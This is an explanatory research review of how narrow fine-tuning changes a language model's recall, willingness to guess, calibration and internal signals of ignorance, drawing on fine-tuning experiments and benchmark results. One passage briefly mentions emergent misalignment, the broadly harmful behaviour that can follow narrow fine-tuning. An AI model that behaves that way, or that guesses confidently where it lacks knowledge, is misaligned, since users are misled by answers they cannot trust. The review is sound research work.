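# How narrow fine-tuning reshapes a language model's broad sense of what it knows

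## What does it mean for a model to know what it knows?

A language model's self-knowledge, as the term is used here, is its ability to tell which questions it can answer correctly and to decline the others. Further training on one narrow subject can impair this ability on unrelated subjects. In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) asked Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model, whose death Kevin Farrell had announced on April 21, 2025. The answer is Pope Francis, but the model's training data ended before that date, and it replied that it knew of no such announcement. After the researchers trained it on unrelated invented facts, it answered "The death of a 14-year-old boy."

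Two competing explanations describe how narrow fine-tuning changes a model's sense of what it knows. In the trait account, self-knowledge depends on a general disposition, something like caution, which training shifts across all topics at once. In the per-fact account, it depends on separate memories, and training disturbs only those related to the new material. Which account we choose depends on what we measure, because a model can misjudge what it knows in several ways that produce similar outputs.

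### How training changes a model

A language model consists of billions of numbers called weights. During pre-training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions of the next token (a word or part of a word). Facts that recur in the text end up in the weights as a by-product, but there is no list of which facts the model has learned or which it lacks.

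Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with the answer the developer wants, and training makes that answer more probable. Developers use it to turn a pre-trained model into a chat assistant, and the model's habit of saying "I don't know" comes largely from this training. Researchers also use it to add facts, as Shen and colleagues did. Because the training rewards only the listed answers, it does not by itself protect other facts or the habit of saying "I don't know".

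Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which uses fewer computing resources, freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Where the model multiplies its input *x* by a matrix *W*, LoRA computes *Wx* + *BAx* and trains only *B* and *A*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, together they hold 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. This limits the form of the change, but the added term can still alter the output for almost any input. A copy of the model that Shen and colleagues trained with LoRA on the same invented facts answered the question about Farrell with "Ringo Starr's."

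### Four measurements

To measure recall of known facts, a researcher collects questions that the model answers correctly before fine-tuning, asks them again afterwards and counts the errors. If the model still answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly, the recall loss is 5%. A score on a general quiz doesn't isolate this loss, because it mixes facts the model lost with facts it never had. Knowledge is also a matter of degree, since a model can answer the same question differently on different tries. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an early study from the AI company Anthropic, therefore sampled 30 answers to each question and used the fraction that were correct as the measure of knowledge.

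Researchers measure a model's willingness to guess by how often it answers questions whose answers it cannot know, such as questions about invented people or about events after its training data ended. This rate depends on the wording of the prompt as well as on the model. Models usually abstain more often when told to answer only if they are certain.

*Confidence and calibration.* A model's confidence is the probability it gives that its answer is right. Researchers can compute it from the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers or ask the model to state it, and the two figures can differ. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers at 80% confidence, about 80 are right. A model that gets only 60 of them right is overconfident by 20 percentage points. To measure calibration across confidence levels, researchers group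 answers by confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size.

Calibration doesn't measure whether right answers get more confidence than wrong ones, which matters a great deal for abstention. If the model gives 80% confidence to all 100 answers, there is no way to tell from its confidence which 40 to withhold. Suppose it gave 90% to each of the 60 right answers and 65% to each of the 40 wrong ones. Its average confidence would still be 80%, and its expected calibration error would be worse, at 32 points, because 65% is far too high for answers that are never right. But discarding the answers below 70% would remove every error. Researchers call this property discrimination. They often measure it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has more confidence than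 a randomly chosen wrong one. The flat 80% scores 0.5, no better than chance, and the second pattern scores a perfect 1.

Jiang, Araki and colleagues reported in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) that T5, BART and GPT-2, three strong models of the day, were not well calibrated on question answering. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration in models of up to 52 billion parameters when the models chose among visible, lettered options. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse. A model further trained on human feedback looked badly calibrated, but dividing its raw scores by 2.5 before converting them to probabilities largely fixed this on three evaluations. Because that constant was the same for every question, it could not have added information about which answers were wrong. That information must have survived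 the training, while the scale of the model's scores shifted.

*The ignorance signal.* As a model processes a question, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called its activity. A probe is a simple classifier trained on this activity to tell questions the model can answer from questions it cannot. If the probe also works on new questions, the activity contains the distinction, even if the model's answer doesn't reflect it. In Llama3-8B-Instruct before fine-tuning, Shen and colleagues found that activity at the last input token fell into clearly separate regions for common facts and for questions about fictitious subjects.

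Probe results need cautious interpretation, because a probe that separates real subjects from fictitious ones may be detecting unfamiliar names, and one that predicts correct answers may be tracking how hard a question is for any model. Kadavath and colleagues faced the second problem when they trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, before giving any. They trained the whole model along with the added output, so P(IK) is more a taught skill than a pure measurement of what was already in the model. They compared two models of roughly equal ability with different pre-training data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's, which suggests some self-knowledge, but the effects were small.

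The same experiments tested whether this ability generalizes to other tasks. When the model was trained only on trivia questions, P(IK) separated known from unknown trivia with an AUROC of 0.86. The AUROC was 0.93 on arithmetic, 0.69 on writing short Python programs, and only 0.61 on predicting the last word of a story passage. Training on all four tasks raised it to 0.88 for Python and 0.85 for stories. On tasks outside the training, P(IK) was often poorly calibrated even where it separated known from unknown well.

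Writers use "hallucination" for changes in several of these quantities. Shen and colleagues apply the word to an invented answer where the model used to decline. Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, apply it to fluent but false output in general, including cases in which a model has stored the fact and fails to produce it. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define a hallucination rate:

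hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

This rate is the share of wrong answers among replies that were not fully correct. It is a good guide to how willing a finished model is to guess, but it can mislead when used to compare a model before and after fine-tuning. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 30. Its rate is 20 out of 50, or 40%. Fine-tuning then damages ten of the facts it knew, and it answers those ten questions wrongly. The rate rises to 30 out of 60, or 50%, although the model still declines the same 30 questions. Its recall got worse, but a reader who saw only the rate would conclude that the model had become more willing to guess.

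### A signal and a threshold

A simple two-stage account connects the measurements. The model first forms an internal signal of how likely it is to be right, then answers if the signal is above a threshold and declines otherwise. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) took this account from research on decisions in humans and animals. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, they found that artificially raising or lowering a model's internal confidence changed how often it declined.

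The ten invented questions below show how the two stages can diverge. The signal is a score between 0 and 1, and "best answer" is what the model would reply if it had to answer.

| Question | Signal | Best answer | Threshold 0.70 | Threshold 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | right | answers | answers |
| 2 | 0.90 | right | answers | answers |
| 3 | 0.85 | right | answers | answers |
| 4 | 0.75 | wrong | answers | answers |
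| 5 | 0.65 | right | declines | answers |
| 6 | 0.55 | wrong | declines | answers |
| 7 | 0.45 | wrong | declines | answers |
| 8 | 0.35 | wrong | declines | answers |
| 9 | 0.25 | wrong | declines | declines |
| 10 | 0.15 | wrong | declines | declines |

The model lacks the right answer to six of the questions. It guesses on one of them at a threshold of 0.70 and on four at 0.30. Lowering the threshold changes neither what the model knows nor the signal column, so the AUROC stays at 0.96 (only questions 4 and 5 are out of order). On a test that counts only right answers, the lower threshold even looks like an improvement, because the score rises from three to four.

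The model would also answer questions 1 to 8 if the threshold stayed at 0.70 and every signal rose by 0.40. Nobody could distinguish this from a lowered threshold by reading the replies. If the signal instead flattened so that all ten questions scored 0.80, the model would answer everything, and no new threshold could restore sensible abstention because the signal would no longer rank the questions. A stricter threshold is enough when the ranking survives.

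In real models the threshold is soft. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a curve for the probability of declining, whose core, leaving aside a term for the difficulty of the question, is

P(decline) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁c))

where *c* is confidence and *b₁* is negative. The threshold is the confidence at which declining and answering are equally likely, −*b₀*/*b₁*, and the size of *b₁* sets how sharply the model switches. With *b₀* = 6 and *b₁* = −10 the threshold is 0.6, and a model with confidence 0.4 declines 88% of the time. Lower *b₀* to 3 and the threshold falls to 0.3; at the same confidence of 0.4 the model now declines only 27% of the time. To keep the two stages apart in the data, the researchers measured confidence in a first round that offered no way to abstain, and added that option in a second.

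They present the scheme as a description of a model's overall behavior and don't claim that any part of the network holds a threshold. "The signal" is also a simplification. Confidence computed from output probabilities and confidence stated in words each helped predict when a model would decline to answer, although stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Both measures appeared to capture only part of some richer information inside the model.

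### Knowledge and guessing in current models

If the threshold is separate from knowledge, models may guess freely or hold back regardless of how much they know. One way to check this is AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Jackson and colleagues built the original version from 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The model gets no documents or search tools and is told to answer only if it is confident. Another model grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* describes the current version, which leaves out questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not comparable with those from 2025.

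On this version, leading models gave wrong answers to between 4% and 59% of the questions they did not get right. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) reports the low figure, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reports the high figure, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Model and effort setting | Questions answered correctly | Hallucination rate |
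|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 57%* |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | second only to Fable 5.2 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65%* | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% |

The starred figures are calculated from the test's net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Fable 5.2 has a net score of 67 and answered 79% of questions correctly, so about 12% of its replies were wrong. The 21% that were not correct include these wrong replies. The results are approximate because of rounding.

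In this group, the models that know the most also guess the most. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has a guessing rate of 8%, lower than nearly every large model. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11% at the high effort setting and 4% at medium. Effort settings control how much a model reasons before it replies, so its tendency to guess can evidently change without any new training.

The exact ranking is only a rough comparison, because each model's rate covers just the questions that model missed, and for Fable 5.2 those are presumably the hardest in the test. Comparing two models with equal accuracy is fairer. On the 2025 version, Grok 4 and GPT-5 at high effort each answered 39% of the questions correctly, but Grok 4's hallucination rate was 64% and GPT-5's was 81%.

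A model can be more accurate than another but worse at discrimination, which means giving its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. Kapikiran and colleagues compared five models on three sets of questions, and the most accurate model did not have the best discrimination on any of them. On medical entrance-exam questions, GPT-4.1 was right about 45% of the time and the far smaller Ministral-3-3B about 20%. With the best of several methods for eliciting confidence, the small model reached an AUROC of 0.74 and GPT-4.1 only 0.67. Both scores are modest, since chance gives 0.5, but these results give no sign that a model must know a subject well for its confidence to be informative.

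### What the two accounts predict

All these comparisons are between finished models or settings. Fine-tuning experiments can show more, because they start from one model and change one thing. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model on contracts between invented companies, then asks it about other invented companies and asks it unanswerable questions about chemistry and medieval history.

On the trait account, a single disposition governs all three subjects. In the picture above, this disposition is one threshold, and training only on confident answers lowers it. Abstention should then fall by similar amounts on companies, chemistry and history. A few dozen examples should be enough because only one threshold has to move, and thousands more should add little. Reversal should be just as quick, so a short course of "I don't know" answers about chemistry should also restore abstention on companies.

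If the per-fact account is right, the damage from fine-tuning should be uneven. Storing a new fact should harm an old one only where their representations inside the model overlap, which is called interference. Performance should drop most on questions about other companies and hardly at all on chemistry. Training on five thousand contracts should do more harm than training on fifty. Repair should be slow because retraining has to reach each damaged memory, and training the model to be cautious about chemistry should not help with companies.

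Recall, guessing, calibration and the ignorance signal each need a separate test because they may not change together. Shen and colleagues designed their remedy to address both kinds of damage. One part limits drift across the whole model, and the other discourages new facts about one subject from spilling over to similar subjects. They offer this division as a working hypothesis.

Similarity is the hardest thing to establish in such tests. Two short questions that both call for a name may overlap heavily inside a model, even if one is about contracts and the other about chemistry. Widespread damage would then fit the per-fact account as well, and the researcher could not tell the accounts apart without measuring the overlap in the model's internal activity instead of judging it by subject alone.

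## Does learning new facts make a model wrong about old ones?

In question-answering experiments, fine-tuning on new facts makes a model wrong about some old ones, mostly after it has memorized the new material. Several researchers had suspected something like this before anyone tested it closely. In a talk at Berkeley in April 2023, John Schulman warned that training a model to give answers it has no basis for may teach it to give baseless answers in general. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the suspicion in a controlled experiment, and much of the later work borrows their design.

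### Sorting facts by how well a model knows them

To find out which facts were new to the model, Gekhman and colleagues tested it on a public set of short questions built from Wikidata, such as "Where is Paris located?" The model was PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model that had only been pre-trained. They asked it each question in ten different prompts, each beginning with four randomly chosen questions of the same kind, with their answers, to show the format.

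For every prompt, the researchers collected one greedy answer, in which the model always takes the most probable next token, and 16 sampled answers, in which it draws tokens partly at random. Each question had ten prompts, which gave 170 answers per question and more than 15 million in total. They used these answers to sort each fact into one of four categories.

| Category | Rule | Example | Share of facts |
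|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | every greedy answer is right | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | some greedy answers are right | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | no greedy answer is right, but some sampled ones are | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | 17% |
| Unknown | no answer is right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

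"Unknown" means that the model never produced the answer, though the fact may have appeared in its pre-training text. The label works well in practice, since the model got at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right after fine-tuning on other facts.

Neighboring categories are less clearly separated. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) applied the same scheme to Qwen2-7B, an open model from Alibaba, then retested it without training in between. Of 35,177 HighlyKnown facts, 3,190 (about 9%) came out as MaybeKnown the second time, and none fell lower. A drop of one category after fine-tuning can therefore be noise, but a drop of two almost certainly isn't.

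### What happened during training

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions, varying the share of Unknown ones from none to all while keeping the mix of question types the same. No subject or answer in the training data appeared in the test, so correct answers had to come from pre-training.

The researchers compared the model at two points in each run of 50 epochs, or passes through the data. "Early stopping" is the epoch when the model was most accurate on a separate set of questions, usually between the fifth and the tenth. "Convergence" is the end of the run, when the model reproduced every training answer.

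Mixes with more Unknown examples gave worse test results. But the dataset size was fixed, so more Unknown examples also meant fewer known ones, and that alone could have caused the drop. The researchers therefore trained again on each mix with the Unknown examples removed. With early stopping, removing them made almost no difference to the test results. By that point the model had learned most of the known examples but only a small share of the Unknown ones, which it learned far more slowly.

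At convergence, models trained on sets containing Unknown examples did clearly worse, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown examples. Models trained for all 50 epochs on known facts alone lost very little, so long training by itself did not cause the decline.

The effect is easiest to see in models trained on a single category. The table shows their accuracy in percent, first on HighlyKnown test questions and then on the whole test.

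| Trained only on | HighlyKnown, early stopping | HighlyKnown, convergence | Whole test, early stopping | Whole test, convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown facts | 98.7 | 98.4 | 40.5 | 40.0 |
| MaybeKnown facts | 98.4 | 97.5 | 43.6 | 43.2 |
| WeaklyKnown facts | 95.0 | 73.5 | 39.2 | 35.4 |
| Unknown facts | 95.6 | 55.8 | 37.5 | 25.8 |

The scores on the whole test look low because a third of its questions are Unknown, and training on other facts can't teach those answers. The fall from 95.6% to 55.8% is striking because, before fine-tuning, the model had answered every one of these questions correctly in all ten greedy attempts. This is an extreme case, since the model was trained only on new facts and went through them 50 times. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found a drop of about 15 points in newer models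 trained on an even mix, which they attribute to interference.

The harm also depended on how well the model already knew the training facts. Training on WeaklyKnown facts, of which the model had at least a trace, lowered its accuracy on HighlyKnown questions by more than 20 points. Training on MaybeKnown facts gave a higher score on the whole test than training on HighlyKnown facts, largely because it improved accuracy on other MaybeKnown questions.

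Even MaybeKnown facts are safer to train on for some models than for others. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on them with LoRA, 3,192 of 34,426 HighlyKnown facts fell to WeaklyKnown or Unknown, a drop that never occurred in the retest. In LLaMA3-8B, only 381 of 34,739 fell that far.

The obvious precaution is to stop fine-tuning early, which researchers have also tried against emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behavior that can follow narrow fine-tuning. Gekhman and colleagues point out that early stopping may work less well when the data covers many tasks, each with its own best stopping point. It also depends on the damage happening late in training. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on invented biographies, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. Fine-tuning on new people quickly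 damaged what the models had stored about earlier ones, while the models learned the new facts more slowly. If larger models sometimes lose old facts before they learn new ones, stopping early will preserve less of what they knew.

### How much harm each new fact does

To estimate the harm, Gekhman and colleagues recorded test accuracy after every epoch, along with the number of known and unknown examples the model had "fitted", meaning that it now gave the training answer. A linear regression on these records gave

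accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples fitted ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples fitted ÷ all examples)

with accuracy in percentage points. Both shares are fractions of the whole training set, so in an even mix neither can exceed 0.5.

Early in training on such a mix, the model might have fitted known examples amounting to 45% of the dataset and unknown ones amounting to 5%. The formula then gives 36.9 + 3.3 − 0.4, or about 39.8. Once the model has fitted the whole dataset, half of it known and half unknown, the result is 36.9 + 3.65 − 4.15 = 36.4. Fitting the remaining known examples raised the result slightly, but fitting the remaining unknown ones lowered it by about ten times as much.

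The researchers measured higher accuracies for the even mix, 43.0% at early stopping and 38.8% at convergence. The formula therefore underestimates accuracy by a few points, but its predicted fall of 3.4 points is close to the measured 4.2. It explains 86% of the variation in the data. This kind of regression can't establish causation, because the number of fitted Unknown examples rises with training time in every run. The runs without Unknown examples are better evidence of causation.

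*Question types absent from training.* The researchers also kept seven types of question out of the training data. They discarded five others as too similar to the training questions, such as "Where did this person die?", which resembles "Where was this person born?" On the seven types, a regression of the same form had smaller coefficients, +3.2 for known examples and −3.0 for unknown ones, around a base of 36.2. It predicts scores of 37.5 and 36.3 for the two cases above, a loss of 1.2 points, or about a third of the loss on familiar types.

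Memorizing the locations of unfamiliar places can make a model worse at saying who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model had probably learned a general behavior of answering without a basis in its knowledge. Their conclusion is close to the trait account, but the effect was also weaker for questions less similar to the training data, as the per-fact account predicts.

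Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found a similar falloff with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. They fine-tuned it on four types of real question, with all the facts of one type unknown to the model. Accuracy fell by 36.9% on that type and by 6.9% on a general test. It fell by only 3.3% on the other three types, presumably because the training data still contained known facts of those types. The drop evidently depends on what else is in the training data, as well as on how similar the questions are.

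### A shortcut past memory

Schulman argues that training on new facts causes harm because the model has no basis for the answers. In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) tested whether facts a model has already seen can cause the same harm.

The researchers built a tiny artificial language in which every fact consists of a subject token, a relation token and an answer token. During pre-training, some subjects appeared very often and most appeared rarely, as in real text. For fine-tuning, they replaced the relation token with a new "question" token, so the models had to learn to retrieve the same facts in a new format. One group of models was fine-tuned on the most common subjects and another on the rarest. All the fine-tuning facts were true and had appeared in pre-training.

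Models that practiced on common subjects did about 10% better on held-out questions. The gap appeared even when the model could recite every fact in the original format, and it shrank with longer pre-training, which stores the rare facts more firmly. Pre-training had included all of these facts, so their absence can't explain the harm. The harm depended on how strongly the model had stored them, which fits the damage WeaklyKnown facts did in PaLM. Some of the harm from Gekhman and colleagues' Unknown facts may therefore have come from facts the model had seen but barely retained.

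Ghosal and colleagues' explanation is that the model relies on a shortcut. When asked for a person's occupation, a model can recall what it has stored about that person or give an answer that suits most questions about occupations, such as "actor". If the fact is weakly stored, recall contributes little during fine-tuning, so training mainly strengthens the shortcut.

They worked this out mathematically for a transformer with a single layer. Attention is the part of the network that decides how much each token of the input contributes to the prediction. In the simplified model, a possible answer gets the score

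score = *A* × (support from the name) + (1 − *A*) × (support from the question type)

where *A* is the attention on the name. Suppose the question type gives "actor" 3 points and "geneticist" 1 point. Two people are in fact geneticists. The name of one gives that answer 10 points, because the model has stored the fact strongly, and the name of the other gives it 4. Neither name supports "actor". (These numbers are invented.)

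| Stored fact | Attention on name | Score for "geneticist" | Score for "actor" | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| strong | 0.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 | right |
| weak | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | right |
| strong | 0.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 | right |
| weak | 0.2 | 1.6 | 2.4 | wrong |

When attention on the name drops to 0.2, the model gets the weakly stored fact wrong. The support from the name is still 4 points, so the fact is still stored, but the model no longer uses it.

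Fine-tuning moves *A* because each training step shifts attention toward whichever part of the input contributed more to the right answer. For a weakly stored fact, that part is often the question-type token. This token is the same whichever person is named, so the shift reduces attention to every name in questions of that type, including names that never appeared in training. Training on strongly stored facts shifts attention back toward the names.

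Neither account of self-knowledge fully matches this. Many facts depend on one shared setting, as in the trait account, but each question type has its own setting. In the one-layer model, a shift on occupations can't affect questions about countries. The theory alone therefore doesn't explain the losses Gekhman and colleagues saw on new question types, though a shift could spread in a real model, where different questions share words and much of the computation that processes them.

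Ghosal and colleagues then looked for the shortcut in real models. From a public question set, they took only questions whose answer was "USA", "soccer" or "actor" and split them by the fame of the subject. One fine-tuning set asked about famous subjects, such as Chrysler, and the other about obscure ones, such as a little-known Robinson, but the answers were the same. The test used only questions with other answers, so a model that had learned to say "actor" would fail. Accuracy was 44.5% after training on famous subjects, 37.4% after training on obscure ones and 20.1% without fine-tuning. Even the obscure facts therefore helped overall, presumably by teaching the format.

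A multiple-choice history test gives better evidence of actual harm. A Llama model with 7 billion parameters scored 61.4% after training on the half of the questions it knew best, but only 58.8% after training on all of them. This harm remained even though the researchers had tuned the stopping point separately for each dataset, whereas early stopping nearly removed the harm in PaLM.

Dang and colleagues also found that Llama paid less attention to subjects' names after training on obscure facts. That is a correlation, but they then repeated their fine-tuning on unknown facts with a penalty for changing the attention layers' output, and much of the loss in accuracy disappeared. This suggests that changes in attention are part of the cause. It is less clear that attention to names is what matters, because accuracy on their general test recovered while attention to names fell even further.

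In another experiment, Dang and colleagues trained a model on facts it didn't know, then on a small batch of facts it did. The model recovered much of its accuracy and did better than one that saw the same examples in shuffled order. It also improved on question types that weren't in the final batch. A model can't relearn a fact from examples about something else, so it must have retained at least some of the "lost" facts.

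### Tests without an "I don't know"

Gekhman and colleagues use the term "hallucination" for recall loss. They did not try to separate cases where the model has lost the fact from cases where it merely fails to retrieve it.

Their main experiments also could not detect a change in willingness to guess, because the models had no option to abstain. PaLM answered 100% of the test questions at both early stopping and convergence. Ghosal and colleagues' experiments could not detect such a change either, because they scored models only on whether they gave the right answer.

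In one experiment, Gekhman and colleagues took the training set that was half known and half unknown examples and changed the answer to every unknown example to "I don't know". The resulting model answered 58.7% of the test questions at early stopping and 55.6% at convergence. In both cases 61.8% of its answers were right, so relabeling stopped accuracy on answered questions from declining.

However, the relabeled model also gave fewer correct answers. At early stopping, it answered about 36% of all questions correctly, compared with 43% for the model that always answered, while wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%. It declined to answer 41% of the questions, although only 33% of all questions were Unknown, so it must have held back on some facts it at least partly knew.

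This shows that training can teach a model to abstain, but not whether learning new facts makes a model abstain less, because the model did not tend to decline questions before the experiment and never learned the new facts. Some readiness to guess may also come from pre-training. Zucchet and colleagues found that as soon as their small models began to store facts about individuals, they also made overconfident predictions about people they had never seen. Measuring what fine-tuning adds requires teaching new facts to a model that already says "I don't know".

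## Is the damage spread evenly, or does it fall on similar facts?

Fine-tuning mainly impairs recall of old facts that resemble the new ones, either in the names involved or in the wording of the question. Kaplan and colleagues varied how closely invented places resembled real cities and found that this resemblance affected recall far more than the number of new facts did. Their result is the strongest support so far for the per-fact account, though it concerns only recall.

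### Three explanations

Kaplan and colleagues set out to separate three explanations for recall loss.

Schulman's behavioral explanation is that the model learns a general habit of answering without a basis. If this habit causes the errors, training on unfamiliar facts should do about the same harm whatever their topic.

The capacity explanation is that a model can store only a limited number of facts, so new ones replace old ones. If so, adding more new facts should erase more old ones, and the losses should include facts of every kind.

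If interference is the cause, as the per-fact account holds, loss should depend on how similar the new subjects are to the old ones.

All three could be partly true. To tell them apart, a researcher has to vary similarity while keeping the number of new facts fixed, then vary the number while keeping similarity fixed.

### Invented cities and random identifiers

The experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B and one type of question, which country a place is in. The researchers made city-like names by splitting real place names into tokens and recombining them. "Bergadena", for example, joins parts of Bergamo and Pasadena. For comparison, they also made random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". They paired every name with a randomly chosen real country, used each country about equally often, and trained the model on between 1,000 and 1,000,000 of these facts.

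In every run the model learned all the new facts and still answered at least 90% of the familiar training questions correctly. The researchers also measured recall on known facts kept out of the training data. City-like names lowered that recall by several points even in small sets, and by 39 points at a million facts. Identifiers lowered it by 0 to 4 points at every size.

This is hard to explain by capacity or by a general habit of answering. A million identifiers should take up about as much capacity as a million city-like names, and both sets train the model to name a country for a place it has never encountered.

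The answers themselves made little difference. When the researchers replaced the real countries with invented ones or random labels, fine-tuning on a million city-like names still lowered the score by 38 to 41 points, and fine-tuning on a million identifiers lowered it by about 4.

Identifiers look so unlike place names that the model might treat them as a separate task. Kaplan and colleagues therefore created two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two tokens of each city-like name with tokens from identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar each kind was to real cities inside the model, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. They then trained on 10,000 facts of each kind.

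| Name of the invented place | Average similarity to real cities | Recall loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| city-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| city-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| city-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Recall loss rises steadily with similarity. The similarities come from the model's last layer, but the four kinds of name keep the same order at every layer after the earliest ones. This comparison has only four points, all from one small model.

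### Why overlap would cause forgetting

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with an associative memory, a store that returns an answer when given a key. The key *k* is the list of numbers by which the model represents a subject, such as Milan. Each possible answer, such as Italy, has its own list of numbers, *u*. Multiplying an answer's list by the transposed key of its subject gives a matrix, and the memory *W* is the sum of these matrices over all stored facts:

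*W* = Σ *u*(answer) *k*(subject)ᵀ

To look up Milan, the model multiplies *W* by Milan's key and compares the result with every answer. The score of an answer *y* is

score of *y* for Milan = *u*(*y*) · *W* *k*(Milan)

and the model gives the answer with the highest score. If all keys were at right angles to one another, Milan's key would retrieve only Milan's fact. Real keys overlap, so each lookup also picks up a little of what the model has stored about other subjects.

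Now the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece. One training step with learning rate *η* changes the memory by

Δ*W* = *η* (*u*(Greece) − *ū*) *k*(Bergadena)ᵀ

where *ū* is the average of all the answers, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. The step moves the memory toward Greece and away from whatever the model would have said. As the model becomes sure of Greece, the difference in brackets shrinks toward zero and learning stops.

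The same step also changes the scores for Milan. Multiplying Δ*W* by Milan's key shows that the score of any answer *y* changes by

*η* [*u*(*y*) · (*u*(Greece) − *ū*)] × [*k*(Bergadena) · *k*(Milan)]

The first bracket depends only on the answers. The second is the overlap between the two keys, *ρ*, which equals their cosine similarity if the keys have length 1. If a step raises the score of Greece by 0.50 for Bergadena, it raises the score of Greece for Milan by about 0.36 when the overlap is 0.71, and by about 0.23 when the overlap is 0.45. The model forgets Milan's country when the combined changes from all the new facts raise the score of Greece, or some other country, above Italy's.

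Because the new facts push toward many different countries, their effects partly cancel, much like steps in random directions. The typical size of the total disturbance grows with the square root of the accumulated overlap *S*. For *M* new facts,

*S* = *ρ*₁² + *ρ*₂² + … + *ρ*_M² = *M* × (average of *ρ*²)

The chance of forgetting then depends on how this disturbance compares with the margin *m*, the lead that Italy had over the runner-up before fine-tuning:

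P(forget) ≈ *g*(*m* ÷ (*η* √(*S*/*d*)))

Here *d* is the number of entries in a key, and *g* is a decreasing function that the theory does not specify. Forgetting increases with the number of new facts and their similarity to the old one, and decreases with a larger margin. The prediction about margins fits another of the researchers' results. After fine-tuning on real facts, accuracy fell by about 13 points on facts the model had always answered correctly, and by about 21 points on facts it had answered correctly only with some prompts.

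For 10,000 identifiers with a similarity of 0.45, *S* is about 10,000 × 0.45², or 2,025. For 10,000 city-like names at 0.71, it is about 5,041. (Squaring the average similarity slightly underestimates the average square.) The square roots are 45 and 71, so the typical disturbance is about 1.6 times as large for city-like names, but the measured recall loss was almost five times as large. A steep *g* could explain this gap, but the law predicts only which set does more harm, not how much more.

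The derivation also assumes that keys stay fixed during training, but the researchers found that they move. With every kind of name, the internal representations of the held-out subjects drifted by about 5% in the first epoch, while the model learned the question format. The drift stopped there with identifiers, but with city-like names it continued to about 11%, and the subjects also moved relative to one another. This is good evidence of interference, although some of it occurs through a mechanism that the formula leaves out.

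### A shift that all facts share

The law ranks sets of facts wrongly when they differ in size. For a million identifiers with an average similarity of 0.45, *S* is at least 202,500. For 10,000 city-like names it is at most 10,000, because similarity cannot exceed 1. The law therefore predicts more harm from the identifiers, but they cause a loss of about 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the city-like names. Kaplan and colleagues attribute the small loss from identifiers to their low overlap with real places, but a similarity of 0.45 is not low enough to offset a hundred times as many facts.

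A possible reason is that most of this similarity is common to almost any two names, and that its effects cancel. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, studied a memory in which every key has a shared part and an individual part:

*k* = √*α* *μ* + √(1 − *α*) *e*

All subjects share the part *μ*, while *e* is random for each. Any two keys therefore overlap by about *α*, even if their subjects have nothing in common. When the answers to the new facts are spread evenly over the possible answers, as the countries were in the identifier experiment, the pushes that act through *μ* largely cancel.

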